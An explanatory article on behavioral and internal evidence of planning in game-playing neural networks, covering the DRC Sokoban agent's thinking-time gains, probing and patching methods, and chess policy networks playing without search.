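# Behavioral signs of planning in game-playing networks and what their internals later showed

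## What planning means and how one looks for it in a network

Planning, in artificial intelligence, means working out a course of action before taking it. Some chess programs, for example, try thousands of continuations on an internal board before they move, because a programmer wrote them to do so. It is harder to tell whether a neural network plans, because training sets the numbers it computes with, called weights, and nobody has to specify whether or how it should think ahead. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) reported that a network they had trained at DeepMind on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban behaved in several ways as a planner would. The networks inside strong chess engines may also plan, since they pick good moves without trying any out. Several groups have since looked inside such networks for the plans their behavior suggested, so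 one can now check how reliably the behavior indicated planning.

### Sokoban and its traps

Hiroyuki Imabayashi created Sokoban (Japanese for "warehouse keeper") in 1981. The player moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, through a walled room with some boxes and an equal number of target squares. Walking into a box pushes it one square, unless a wall or another box blocks it. The player cannot pull boxes. The level ends when every box is on a target.

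Here is a small position, with A for the agent, B for the box, T for the target, dots for empty floor and # for wall:

```
# # # # # # #
# . . . . . #
# A B . . . #
# . . . T . #
# . . . . . #
# # # # # # #
```

The quickest solution takes five moves: right, right, up, right, down. The agent pushes the box right twice, steps up and then right to stand above it, and pushes it down onto the target. Other orders of pushing also work but take longer. For instance, the agent can walk round to the top first, push the box down, go back to the box's left side and push it right twice, which takes seven moves.

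Suppose the agent pushes the box one square too far down, into the bottom row. It can't push the box back up, because it would have to stand below the box, where the wall is. The box can still move left and right, but the target is one row higher, so the level is lost even though the board looks much as it did before. A box in a corner cannot move at all. In this room, the level is lost if the box enters any of the 14 squares along the walls, out of 20 floor squares. *Solvable Sokoban Without a Solver via Diffusion* (2026) describes how a solver program finds such "dead cells" by starting from each target, pulling an imaginary box outward, and marking every square the box never reaches.

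Levels with several boxes have a second kind of trap, because the boxes can block each other. *PushWorld* (2023), a benchmark of related puzzles, notes that reaching one goal in the wrong order may make another unreachable. Guez and colleagues gave their agents 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and subtracted 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. This scoring can tempt an agent to take the nearest point, even though its first box may then block a corridor and put the 10 points out of reach.

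Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that deciding whether a Sokoban level has a solution is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and possibly an enormous amount of time. Even the shortest solution can be exponentially long. The theorem covers levels of any size, but the levels in these experiments are only ten squares by ten, including the outer wall, with four boxes. The median solution length in the standard training set is 30 steps, according to *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024). Such levels are useful for studying planning because a computer can generate hundreds of thousands of them, so memorizing solutions helps little, and because a careless early push can make a level unsolvable.

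### Learning from reward, with and without a model

The Sokoban agents learned by model-free training, that is, from reward alone. At each step the network outputs a probability for every available move and an estimate, *v*, of the reward still to come. Training compares that estimate with the reward that followed, *g*, and shifts the weights in proportion to (*g* − *v*) in the direction that makes the chosen move more probable. The agent therefore makes the move more often in similar positions if the reward was higher than expected, and less often if it was lower. Training doesn't require the network to predict the next board or list future moves.

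Model-based methods do use such predictions. They give the agent a model of its environment, either hand-written or learned, and a procedure for planning with it. Textbook usage sharply distinguishes them from model-free methods, which *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as "viewed as almost the opposite of planning".

The distinction is a little different in chess. AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess, shogi and Go, and Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine built on the same pattern, both combine a network with an external procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. The search plays out continuations on a simulated board, using the network to suggest moves and evaluate the resulting positions, and the engine plays the move that comes out best. The part of the network that suggests moves is called the policy network. On its own, it takes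 in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move in one pass through its layers, without trying any of them. Any foresight it has must arise within that pass, so *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela's network with the search switched off. That network was not strictly model-free, since it had learned to imitate the results of tree searches by an earlier model.

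### Plan, look-ahead and search

People use "planning" for several things that do not always occur together. A *plan* is a sequence of future actions that the agent represents before it takes them. *Look-ahead* is the use of information about future moves to choose the present one, possibly along a single line of play. Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish plans from *search*, which they define as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value.

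The small room shows how an agent could have a plan without searching. Imagine three agents that all play right, right, up, right, down. The first follows a fixed rule for each situation as it arises, such as pushing the box right if it is above and to the left of the target. Its activations never contain a future move, so it has no plan. The second draws a path from the box along its row until the path is above the target, then down. It holds the whole route before its first step and follows it, so it has a plan and is looking ahead, but it never represents an alternative. The third is the only one that searches, because it builds both this route and the one that starts round the top, compares their lengths of five and seven moves, and takes the shorter.

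A wall on the middle square of the top row would help tell them apart. The agent could then reach the square above the box only by going all the way round, so the route that begins with two pushes to the right would take nine moves, while the one that starts round the top would still take seven. The searching agent would switch to the shorter route, but the path-drawing agent would probably start pushing right as before, unless its drawing routine could detect the detour. The test is less conclusive for the reflex agent, because with enough training on similar rooms it might have learned a special rule for this wall.

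Real networks may not fit neatly into one of these categories. Jenner and colleagues claim that Leela looks ahead along a single line of play, and leave open whether it compares lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the same network considers several move sequences. This is closer to search, but it counts as search only if the network also evaluates the sequences and chooses among them.

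### Defining planning by mechanism or by effect

Many definitions of planning require explicit deliberation with a model, in which the agent simulates possible futures and picks its actions accordingly. Guez and colleagues objected that this defines planning by its mechanism, when one might equally define it by the foresight it produces. They asked whether a definition should rule out planning in a deep network that had learned from examples to emulate a planner almost perfectly. Leela's policy network, which was trained on the output of searches, is fairly close to this case. Guez and colleagues took what they called a behaviourist approach and treated planning as a property of how an agent acts. On this view, a planner should generalize across a huge space of situations, learn from modest amounts of data and do better when it has more time to think.

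At the other extreme, *From model-based learning to model-free behaviour with Meta-Interpretive Learning* (2025) defines a model-free agent as one that selects actions without a model and therefore without a plan. Under that definition, calling the Sokoban agent model-free rules out planning before anyone examines the network.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, take a position in between, which is more useful for studying a network's internals. They define planning by its mechanism but don't require an explicit model. An agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, however it makes those predictions, and lets them influence what it does. The path-drawing agent in the small room would have a plan by the definition above but fail this test, because it never checks its route. Two papers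 can therefore agree on every measurement and disagree on whether an agent "plans", so the narrower words (plan, look-ahead, search) are safer.

Learned heuristics can produce much of the behavior that looks like planning. Jenner and colleagues give the example of the knight fork, a move that attacks two pieces at once. A network could learn to play forks from what they look like on the board, without representing the captures that follow. Better play with extra time is harder to explain without planning, but it can still have another explanation. If a network's layers pass information mainly between neighboring squares, it may need several passes before information about a wall on the far side of the room reaches the box. More passes would then improve its play even if it represented no future moves.

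The inference can also fail in the other direction. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found chess puzzles where the correct solution appears in Leela's middle layers but later layers override it. Someone who watched only the moves would conclude that the network had not found the solution.

### Tools for looking inside

When a network processes a position, it produces activations, the intermediate numbers passed from layer to layer. A *probe* is a simple model trained to read one piece of information from them. The usual kind, a linear probe, has a list of weights *w*ₖ for each possible answer *k*. It scores each answer as *w*ₖ · *g*, where *g* is the list of activations, and returns the answer with the highest score.

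Bush and colleagues probed a Sokoban agent whose layers keep 32 numbers for every square of the board. From the numbers at one square, their box-direction probe had to predict which way the agent would next push a box off that square: up, down, left, right or never. They took the correct answers from the agent's later moves. For the five-move solution above, the correct answers would be "right" on the box's starting square and the square to its right, "down" on the square above the target, and "never" everywhere else.

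A successful probe may have computed the answer itself, so it needs a baseline. Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw board, and Jenner and colleagues trained theirs on a copy of Leela with random weights. Since the correct answer for most squares is "never", a probe that always predicted "never" would look accurate. Bush and colleagues therefore report F1, which combines the share of a probe's predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it catches. The raw-board probe scored 0.96 on "never", 0.31 on "right" and zero on the other directions, while the probe on the agent's middle layer scored above 0.91 on all four directions. The comparison somewhat favors the agent, because a single square of the raw board contains almost no information about routes. When the baseline probe is given a three-by-three patch, its score rises to about 0.4 per direction,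 still far below that of the agent's probe.

Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present, and later computation may not use it. Testing whether it does requires a *causal intervention*, which means changing the activations and checking whether the behavior changes as predicted. Taufeeque and colleagues include this test in their definition of a causally represented plan: a simple model must be able to decode the future actions from the network's state, and modifying that state must alter the plan and the actions together. Bush and colleagues intervened by adding the probe's own weights for a class such as "never" to the activations on squares along the agent's preferred route. This test also needs a control. On levels with a short and a long route, adding vectors from untrained probes sent the agent the long way in roughly 30% of cases, with wide variation between vectors,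 so a similar rate from trained probes would not have been evidence that the network uses the information. The trained probes succeeded in 90% or more of cases.

*Activation patching* doesn't require guessing beforehand what an activation means. Jenner and colleagues run Leela on a chess position and again on a copy with one small change, such as an extra piece. They then repeat the first run, replacing a single activation with its value from the second. If the network's preference for the right move drops sharply, that activation carried information about the position that the network's answer depended on. They measure the fall in log odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the right move. A fall of 1.5 lowers a move's probability from 50% to about 18%.

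A drastic change to the position affects nearly every activation, so it reveals little about look-ahead in particular. Jenner and colleagues therefore picked small changes that altered Leela's choice of move but hardly affected a weaker network, reasoning that shallow heuristics would miss them.

*Ablation* is a blunter method that removes a component, typically by setting its output to zero, and measures how much worse the network performs. Removing enough of any network will break it, so a drop in performance is informative only when removing comparable components causes a much smaller drop.

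### Three questions to put to a clue

A behavioral clue can bear on three separate questions about the internals.

The first question is whether the network contains a plan. The answer is yes only if a probe predicts future moves clearly better than its baseline and editing the representation it reads redirects the agent. The second is whether the plan improves with more computation. One can test this by holding the board still, reading the plan after each internal pass and checking whether it gets closer to the moves the agent finally makes. The third is what procedure builds the plan, and whether that procedure amounts to search. Probes give hints, but a full answer has to come from the weights. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives this type of answer for a Sokoban network, in which small filters lengthen a path forward from the boxes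 and backward from the goals.

A behavioral sign helps predict what a network does internally only if the prediction could turn out to be wrong. Solving hard levels supports only a weak prediction, since good enough heuristics could solve them too. Solving more levels after extra thinking steps (steps on which the agent sees the same position again and its action has no effect) supports a stronger one. If the gain comes from a plan, the plan should get better during those steps, and a probe could have found that it stayed the same. But the gain doesn't show which planning procedure the network uses, because a tree search, a single path under repair and a path growing from both ends would all benefit from more time.

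Hypotheses about internals can fail this sort of test. Bush and colleagues also tested whether their agent stored its plan as a list of the actions to take in one step, two steps, and so on up to ten. They trained probes on an entire layer at once, with 10,240 parameters each compared with 160 for the single-square probes, but these did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. They concluded that the agent does not plan with such a list, or at least does not store one in a form that a linear probe can read. An agent that stored its plan as a list could have played exactly the same moves as one that stored it as arrows on a map.

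## 2019: a Sokoban agent that solves more levels when given time to think

Guez and colleagues judged their agent by its behavior, using the standards they had set for a planner: how well it handles levels it has never seen, how few levels it needs to learn from, and whether extra computing time improves its play. They did not look for lists or arrows in its activations.

They also built no planning procedure into the network, unlike several earlier designs. I2A (imagination-augmented agents), a 2017 DeepMind agent, learns a model of the game and uses it to simulate possible futures. A value iteration network repeats the update rule of a textbook planning algorithm. ATreeC expands a small tree of possible futures inside the network, two or three moves deep in these experiments. Guez and colleagues used only standard components and trained them on reward alone, so any planning in the finished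 agent would have to come from training.

### How the DRC works

The network is called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. DRC(D,N) stacks D layers and runs the whole stack N times before each move. Each run is called a *tick*. Most of the experiments use DRC(3,3), which makes nine layer passes per move.

The agent's input is an 80-by-80-pixel color image of the room, in which each square is 8 by 8 pixels. An encoder with two convolutional layers shrinks the image to a 10-by-10 grid with 32 numbers per square. These layers slide the same small filters over the whole image, so the grid keeps the layout of the room.

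The three stacked layers are ConvLSTMs. An LSTM ("long short-term memory") is a network that carries a state from one moment to the next and has *gates*, numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state it keeps and how much new information it lets in. The convolutional version keeps a separate state for every square and updates each square from the three-by-three block around it. Every layer has a cell state *c*, its longer-term store, and a hidden state *h*, which the other layers can read. Both hold 32 numbers per square. At each tick a layer collects its inputs, *z*, and computes

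```
f = σ(W_f ∗ z + b_f)
i = σ(W_i ∗ z + b_i)
o = σ(W_o ∗ z + b_o)
c_new = f ⊙ c_old + i ⊙ tanh(W_c ∗ z + b_c)
h_new = o ⊙ tanh(c_new)
```

Here ∗ means applying a three-by-three filter across the board, ⊙ means multiplying two arrays entry by entry, σ squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1, and tanh squeezes it into −1 to 1. Training sets the *W*s and *b*s. If the forget gate *f* is near 1 on some square and the input gate *i* is near 0, the number stored there barely changes during the tick. If *f* is near 0, the layer erases it. The output gate *o* controls how much of the stored information the layer passes to the other layers.

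At every tick, each layer's inputs *z* include the encoded board, the hidden state of the layer below, and the layer's own hidden state from the previous tick. Since the board is always an input, the network does not have to store the room's layout in its state.

Two additions help information spread through the network. The bottom layer has no layer beneath it, so a *top-down connection* gives it the top layer's hidden state from the previous tick. This lets the nine layer passes of a move build on one another. The second addition, *pool-and-inject*, carries information across the board. A three-by-three filter reaches only one square in each direction, so information about a distant wall would otherwise need many passes to arrive. After each tick, every layer takes the average and maximum of each of its 32 channels over the whole board, passes these values through learned weights, and copies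 the result to every square for the next tick. The result can indicate that something is present somewhere on the board, but not where.

One full game step of DRC(3,3) is

```
s_t = F(F(F(s_{t−1}, x_t), x_t), x_t)
```

where *x* is the encoded board, *F* is one tick through the three layers, with the same weights each time, and *s* is everything the layers store, which comes to 19,200 numbers. After the third tick a small network with 256 hidden units reads the top layer's output and produces the move probabilities and the value estimate *v*. The state then passes on to the next game step.

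Training traced errors back through 20 game steps, or 60 ticks, so it could strengthen a computation that helped many moves later. This matters if the agent is going to prepare on one step what it will use on a later one.

Guez and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the network to see which mattered. A simpler gated module with half as many weights did almost as well as the ConvLSTM. Without pool-and-inject, the network learned more slowly but ended at the same level. Without the top-down connection, it finished slightly lower and varied more between runs. Replacing the ConvLSTMs with ordinary LSTMs, which flatten the board into one long list of numbers, made performance much worse. The network could do without repeated ticks, however. When trained directly on harder levels, DRC(9,1), with nine layers and a single tick, learned more slowly at first but reached 94% after a billion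 steps, against 91.5% for DRC(3,3). Nine ticks of a single layer did worse than either arrangement. So the network needed depth and a state laid out like the board, and ticks were one way to add depth without adding weights.

### Levels the agent had never seen

Guez and colleagues made their main comparison after a billion game steps of training on the standard set of 900,000 levels. An episode lasts at most 120 steps, so the agent met each level at least nine times on average, often enough to memorize some of them, and they scored it on separate levels for that reason. DRC(3,3) solved 99% of these, while I2A solved 84% and a ResNet, a deep network with shortcuts between its layers and no memory from one step to the next, solved 96%. The ResNet had about 52.6 million weights, compared with about 2 million for the DRC.

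The I2A figure probably understates how well that design can perform. Its developers had reported 90%, but they had trained its model of the game beforehand and could generate unlimited new levels. Guez and colleagues trained the model together with the agent, on a fixed set of levels. They treated the value iteration network more favorably, averaging its five best runs from a large sweep of settings, and the DRC still beat it.

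Guez and colleagues made two sets of harder levels by filtering. For the medium set, they trained a DRC(1,1) whose state they wiped after every step, and kept only newly generated levels that this network failed to solve in ten attempts. For the hard set, they filtered levels the same way with a DRC(3,3), which left 3,332. Their best agents solved 95% of the medium test levels and 80% of the hard ones. A tree search that used a DRC(1,1) to suggest moves solved 94% of the hard levels, but it took ten hours, while the DRC(9,1) needed less than 48 minutes.

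They also tested the agents on levels with seven boxes, after training them only on levels with four. The success rate of DRC(3,3) fell by 3.5%, DRC(1,1)'s by 18.5%, and I2A's by a reported 34% in the same test. This is somewhat better evidence of planning than the 99%, because more boxes in the same space get in each other's way more often, and an agent that handled each box as if it were the only one should have done worse.

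But good heuristics could explain all of these results, and the ResNet solved 96% of ordinary levels without storing anything between moves.

### Learning from few levels

To test how much data the agent needed, Guez and colleagues trained DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,1) on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 levels. They measured the *generalization gap*, the share of training levels an agent solves minus the share of test levels it solves. A network that had memorized its training levels would have a large gap. With 10,000 levels, the gap was 6.5% for DRC(3,3) and 33.5% for DRC(1,1).

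The larger network, DRC(3,3), did better on new levels even though it has more room to memorize. It has only about 300,000 more weights than the smaller network's 1.75 million, but it does about three times as much computation per move. The extra computation may have made it easier to learn a general method than to store solutions. Guez and colleagues also trained both networks to copy an expert's moves, without any reward. DRC(3,3) again did better on new levels, even though both networks made similar errors on the small training sets, so its advantage does not come only from finding solutions by chance more often during play.

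Agents trained on 1,000 levels did worse even on those levels. The paper's explanation is that a large set contains some easy levels that an agent can solve early in training and learn from, while a small set may not contain enough of them.

The experiment is evidence against memorization, but it doesn't show whether the network plans or has learned good rules. Convolutional layers apply the same filter to every square, so a rule learned in one corner of one level immediately applies everywhere. That alone lets a network learn from little data, whether it uses its filters to recognize traps or to lay out routes.

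### Ten idle steps

To test the effect of thinking time, Guez and colleagues took agents already trained on the standard levels and replaced their actions with *no-ops*, which do nothing, for up to ten steps at the start of each episode. With these thinking steps, DRC networks solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels, while a fully connected LSTM did not improve.

They ran five networks on the same 5,000 levels, so the gain is unlikely to come from a lucky selection. If the 5% means percentage points, the agent solved a net 250 or so more levels, since the extra steps may also have made it fail a few that it would otherwise have solved. Taufeeque and colleagues, who trained their own DRC(3,3) in 2024, found a similar gain and traced it to the agent's habit of walking in circles before committing to a course of action.

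The no-op test is the sharpest of the three because it compares an agent with itself. Comparing a DRC with a ResNet means comparing two designs that differ in size, depth and ease of training, any of which could explain the result. With and without no-ops, the weights are the same and so is the level. The agent does not gain information either, because a Sokoban board is fully visible from the start and nothing on it moves by itself. Write *G* for a full game step (three ticks). Without no-ops, the agent chooses its first move from

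```
s_1 = G(s_0, x)
```

and after ten no-ops it chooses from

```
s_11 = G(G(… G(s_0, x) …, x), x)
```

with the same *x* throughout. For DRC(3,3) that means 99 layer passes before the first move instead of nine. If the agent plays better from *s*₁₁, the further computation on its stored state must be the reason, because nothing else differs.

The test could also have shown no gain, or even a loss. The ResNet would produce the same output however often it received the same picture, so its gain would be exactly zero. A recurrent network whose state had already settled, so that *G*(*s*, *x*) = *s*, would gain nothing either. A recurrent network could easily get worse, since ordinary training never forced it to process ten identical boards before its first move, and its state might have drifted to one that produced worse moves.

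The choice of levels made the effect easier to see. An agent that solves 99% of ordinary levels has almost no room to improve on them, but the medium set consists of levels that a network without memory had repeatedly failed. Computation carried over from earlier steps probably matters more on those levels than on average ones, so the 5% gain is not an estimate of how much thinking time helps in Sokoban generally.

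A planner should also need more time for harder positions, but a network that runs a fixed number of ticks per move cannot show this. *Looped Actor* (Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, 2026) trained a model-free transformer that repeats one block until its move probabilities stop changing. On the levels it solved, it used more repetitions when more pushes remained. We would expect this pattern if the extra repetitions help work out a solution, though the result is evidence about this transformer rather than the DRC.

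### What the authors claimed

In the abstract, Guez and colleagues say only that a model-free agent can learn to exhibit many of the characteristics associated with a model-based planner. In the discussion, they go further and take their results to suggest that the networks had learned an approximate planning algorithm suited to the domain. On their account, extra time helps because the network appears to compute its plan as it goes, over many steps.

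The paper doesn't say what such a plan would consist of, where in the state it would be, or what observation would rule it out. Taufeeque and colleagues later complained that the claim of internal planning "did not make precise what this means". The omission is understandable in a paper that treats planning as a property of behavior, but it left readers to supply the mechanism themselves. On the AI Alignment Forum, *Pacing outside the box* described the thinking-time gain as "highly suggestive of planning" and called the agent a mesa-optimizer, a term for a trained system that has itself learned to pursue a goal by internal reasoning. The gain is only weak evidence for that, because a network can use more time to improve a single route without ever comparing it with another by how well each serves a goal.

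### What must be true of the stored state

Suppose the agent fails a level when it starts at once but solves it after ten no-ops. The difference must lie in the numbers it stores. Those numbers must affect its moves, and they must keep changing after the first game step, or the extra steps would make no difference. On average, the extra steps must also change them in ways that improve its play. The network therefore refines its stored state over repeated steps.

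The refinement presumably continues during ordinary play, when the board changes one move at a time and most of what the network has worked out still applies. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*. They trained Sokoban agents modeled on the DRC, without repeated ticks, and compared agents that carried their state from step to step with agents that did not, using about the same computation per move. The agents with carried state earned higher returns at every compute budget, and two to four layers were enough for them. Agents without it needed more depth, and at the largest budget their returns were still improving at sixteen layers.

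They also took two of the agents that carry state between moves and probed that state for the directions in which the agent would later walk. At the start of a level, the four-layer agent's state predicted more of the path than the two-layer agent's, but the two-layer agent caught up within a few steps, and the two scored almost equally well. Both results fit the idea that an agent can leave some computation for the next move when it runs out of time on this one. Part of the benefit of carried state could have a simpler explanation, since an agent that remembers which of two good routes it has started on won't switch back and forth between them.

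The 2019 results give one hint about how the network arranges its state. The networks that improved with no-ops keep a separate memory for each square. The flat LSTM, which does not, played poorly and did not improve with no-ops. Whatever the DRC refines is probably easier to compute in a memory laid out like the room. The results don't show what that memory contains, which might be directions of movement for the boxes, directions for the agent, or a score for each square.

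The gain also doesn't show which direction the network works in or whether it compares alternatives, because any procedure that builds routes piece by piece would get further in 33 ticks than in three.

### Explanations without a plan

The main doubt, raised by Bush and colleagues, is whether the DRC plans or its behavior is "merely a result of complex learned heuristics". Heuristics could plausibly explain the generalization and data results. The thinking-time result is harder to explain this way. A rule that gets the answer directly from the board would gain nothing from processing the same board ten more times, so the heuristic would have to be one that takes time to compute.

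One such heuristic is the solver's method of finding "dead cells" by pulling an imaginary box outward from the target. In the small room described earlier, only six squares are safe for the box, and the farthest, where the box starts, is three pulls from the target. A network that spread this marking by one square per pass would find five of the six after two passes, but would treat the box's starting square as dead until the third. Extra time would help this network avoid more fatal pushes, even though it would not represent any future moves.

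If it also counted the pulls, it would have a map of distances, and it could choose a push by looking for a neighboring square with a smaller number. Value iteration, the method built into one of the networks that the DRC outperformed, works much like this. This would count as planning by a textbook definition, and certainly by the behavioral standard of 2019. But there would be no plan in the narrower sense, because a map of distances doesn't list future actions.

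The extra steps might also only give information about distant walls time to spread through the network, but this seems doubtful for DRC(3,3). Its nine layer passes can carry information nine squares in a single game step, and the room inside the outer wall is only eight squares wide. Pool-and-inject is faster still, though it does not convey position. Information can therefore cross the board in a straight line in one step, and would need more only if it had to follow winding corridors or go through several rounds of processing on each square. The comparison with the fully connected LSTM does not settle the question, because that network mixes information from all squares at every update and has no such delay to make up for.

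The agent may also play badly in its first few steps. Its state starts out blank and takes a few steps to fill, so an early push may be poorly chosen. No-ops would then help by letting the state fill before the agent pushes anything. The LSTM also starts from a blank state and did not benefit from no-ops, so this can't be true of recurrent networks in general, but it might be true of the DRC. This explanation is partly compatible with planning, since the state might be filling with a plan.

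These accounts do imply different things about the activations. Dead cells depend only on the walls and targets, so a network that computed nothing else would mark the same cells whichever way it later pushed the boxes. If the network held a plan, its activations would depend on the route the agent was about to take, and editing that part of them could send the agent the other way.

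## 2018 to early 2024: strong chess without search, and concept probing in AlphaZero

Chess has no counterpart to the ten idle steps. A policy network picks its move in a single pass and would pick the same one however often it processed the position, so nobody can test whether it plays better with more time. The possible sign of planning in chess was playing strength. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which appeared in a preprint in 2017 and in the journal *Science* in 2018, beat the engine Stockfish. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions per second, against 70 million for Stockfish. A search that small can win only if the network guides it well, and switching the search off shows how much the network contributes.

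### Training one pass to match a search

AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. Before each move in these games it runs 800 simulations, each of which follows some line of play, and it counts how many of them begin with each legal move. Suppose that 600 begin with a rook sacrifice, 150 with a quiet rook move and 50 with a pawn push. The training target for that position, π, is then 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06. Training adjusts the network's own probabilities, *p*, to reduce

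```
− Σ π(a) · log p(a)      (summed over the legal moves a)
```

together with an error term for the value estimate. The sum is smallest when *p* equals π, so training pulls the network's immediate output toward the preferences that the search reached after 800 simulations. Every 1,000 training steps a newer copy of the network takes over the self-play games. Its searches start from better suggestions and so produce better targets. Leela learns from the same kind of data. According to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), its policy output fits the search's visit counts and its value output fits the results of games.

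This gives some reason to suspect look-ahead. If the rook sacrifice works only because of a forced reply and a follow-up, a network that gives it a probability of 0.75 has reached the same answer as a procedure that examined both. But the training target contains only move probabilities, not the reply or the follow-up, and training favors any computation that gets those probabilities right.

### Strength with the search switched off

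Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, measured how well transformers play chess without search. The paper first appeared in February 2024 as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They ran a tournament with 400 games between each pair of engines. They also tested every engine on 10,000 puzzles from Lichess, counting a puzzle as solved only if every move matched the solution.

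AlphaZero and Leela were each tested in three versions. The policy version plays the move that the policy network gives the highest probability. The value version evaluates the position after each legal move and plays the move that leaves the opponent worst off. The full version runs 400 simulations of tree search.

| | Policy network alone | Value network alone | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
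| AlphaZero, tournament Elo | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| AlphaZero, puzzles solved | 56.1% | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Leela, tournament Elo | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Leela, puzzles solved | 88.6% | 95.9% | 99.6% |

The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results. Leela's policy network is rated 566 points below Leela with search, so it should score about four points in a hundred games between them. The computation in a single pass through the network therefore falls well short of reproducing the search.

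Leela's policy network is still strong by human standards, though the evidence is indirect. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict Stockfish's evaluation of every legal move, using 15.3 billion evaluations from 10 million human games. The transformer rated 2299 in the engine tournament, level with Leela's policy network within the margin of error, and 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. *Beyond Search-Imitation* cites the gap between these ratings as a reason to avoid the word "grandmaster", because a rating depends so much on the opponents. Ruoss and colleagues did not play Leela's policy network against humans, but its similar score against engines suggests that most people would lose to it too.

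The term "without search" also covers slightly different methods. The transformer scores each legal move in a separate pass, about thirty passes per position. The value versions place each candidate move on the board, which is in effect an external search one move deep. Only the policy versions choose a move in a single pass, so they show most clearly what a network does by itself.

Lc0 (2024), the project that develops Leela, published its own comparison in the same month. It tested its networks on 1,000 Lichess puzzles, concentrating on those rated between 2200 and 2800. Its newest network, BT4, solved more of them with its policy output alone than DeepMind's transformer had solved by scoring every move. However, the developers were testing their own networks, and they took DeepMind's results from the published chart instead of running the transformer on the same puzzles. Lc0 also found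 that choosing moves by value is worth about 150 Elo more than choosing by policy, which broadly agrees with the 126 Elo gap for Leela in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament.

Another Lc0 comparison is more directly relevant to what a network gets from search. T2 and T80 have the same architecture, but T80's policy does considerably better on the hardest puzzles, which Lc0 credits to reinforcement learning.

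### Patterns or calculation

We can't tell from a network's strength how it finds its moves, as a famous checkmate illustrates. Black's king is on h8, behind its own pawns on g7 and h7, with a black rook on f8. White has a knight on h6 and a queen that can reach g8. White sacrifices the queen on g8. The king can't take it because the knight guards that square, so the rook has to. The rook now blocks the king's only escape square and no longer guards f7, so the knight moves there and gives checkmate.

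A network could find the queen move by representing the rook's capture and the knight's jump that follow. It could also have learned that the queen goes to g8 when the knight, king, pawns and queen stand in this arrangement. Networks of either kind learn from the same target and give the same move. One can try to separate them with an exception, such as adding a black queen on e7, which would capture the knight on f7. But a network trained on many millions of positions may have learned that exception too, and the exceptions to it.

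Ruoss and colleagues argue that their transformer can't be recalling positions, since only 1.33% of the puzzle boards appear in its training set. That rules out memorized boards, but the transformer could still be recalling patterns. The checkmate above, for example, is the same pattern whether or not White also has a pawn on a4.

Puzzles also require less foresight than the length of their solutions suggests. Many solutions run to several moves, but the network receives a new board after each reply and only has to find the next move. In a two-move checkmate that begins with a sacrifice, for example, the sacrifice has already happened by the second move and checkmate is one move away. The first move is the main test of foresight, and a score for the whole sequence doesn't isolate it.

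Leela's gain in strength from switching to transformers is similarly ambiguous. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024) explains that its older convolutional networks, like AlphaZero's, passed information between adjacent squares and often missed ideas involving distant squares. In a transformer, any square can draw on any other directly. Matovic, in *Lc0 Blog Post*, quotes the team's estimate that BT4's policy is nearly 300 Elo stronger than that of its best convolutional network. The gain could come from calculating long bishop moves in fewer layers or from recognizing patterns that span the whole board.

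### Probing AlphaZero for chess concepts

From 2021 to 2023, three groups looked for concepts inside AlphaZero-style networks. None of them set out to test for look-ahead, but some of their work is relevant to it because certain chess concepts, such as a threat of checkmate, involve moves not yet played.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021, published in *PNAS* in 2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues asked whether a network that had never seen a human game represents the ideas that human players use. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. For example, one function gives 1 if the side to move has both its bishops and 0 if it doesn't. They took more complicated concepts from the evaluation code of Stockfish 8, which scores material, mobility, king safety, threats and space. They also wrote 116 of their own, including forks, pins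 and features of the pawn structure.

AlphaZero's network has 20 blocks of layers, and each block outputs 256 numbers for every square, or 16,384 in all. For each concept, the researchers trained a linear probe on these numbers, using about 100,000 positions from human games. Training minimized the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the probe's weights. The penalty drives most weights to zero, so the probe can use only a small fraction of the activations, which limits its ability to compute the concept itself. For concepts with a range of values, they scored the probe by *r*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. For yes-or-no concepts, they balanced the examples and rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. As baselines, they trained the same probes to predict concepts from the raw board and to predict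 random numbers instead of concepts.

They repeated this for every block and for many saved copies of the network over a million training steps. For each concept, this gives a grid showing when in training and how deep in the network the concept becomes readable. Scores for many concepts begin to climb at around 32,000 steps. Stockfish's total evaluation is almost unreadable early on, but its score starts to rise after 16,000 steps and passes an *r*² of 0.75 by the tenth block at 64,000 steps. A second training run gave very similar grids.

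McGrath and colleagues also predicted AlphaZero's value estimate from a few concepts to find out which ones mattered to it. Material began to contribute first, at about 16,000 training steps, followed by king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. The network's implicit piece values settled near the conventional ones after 128,000 steps.

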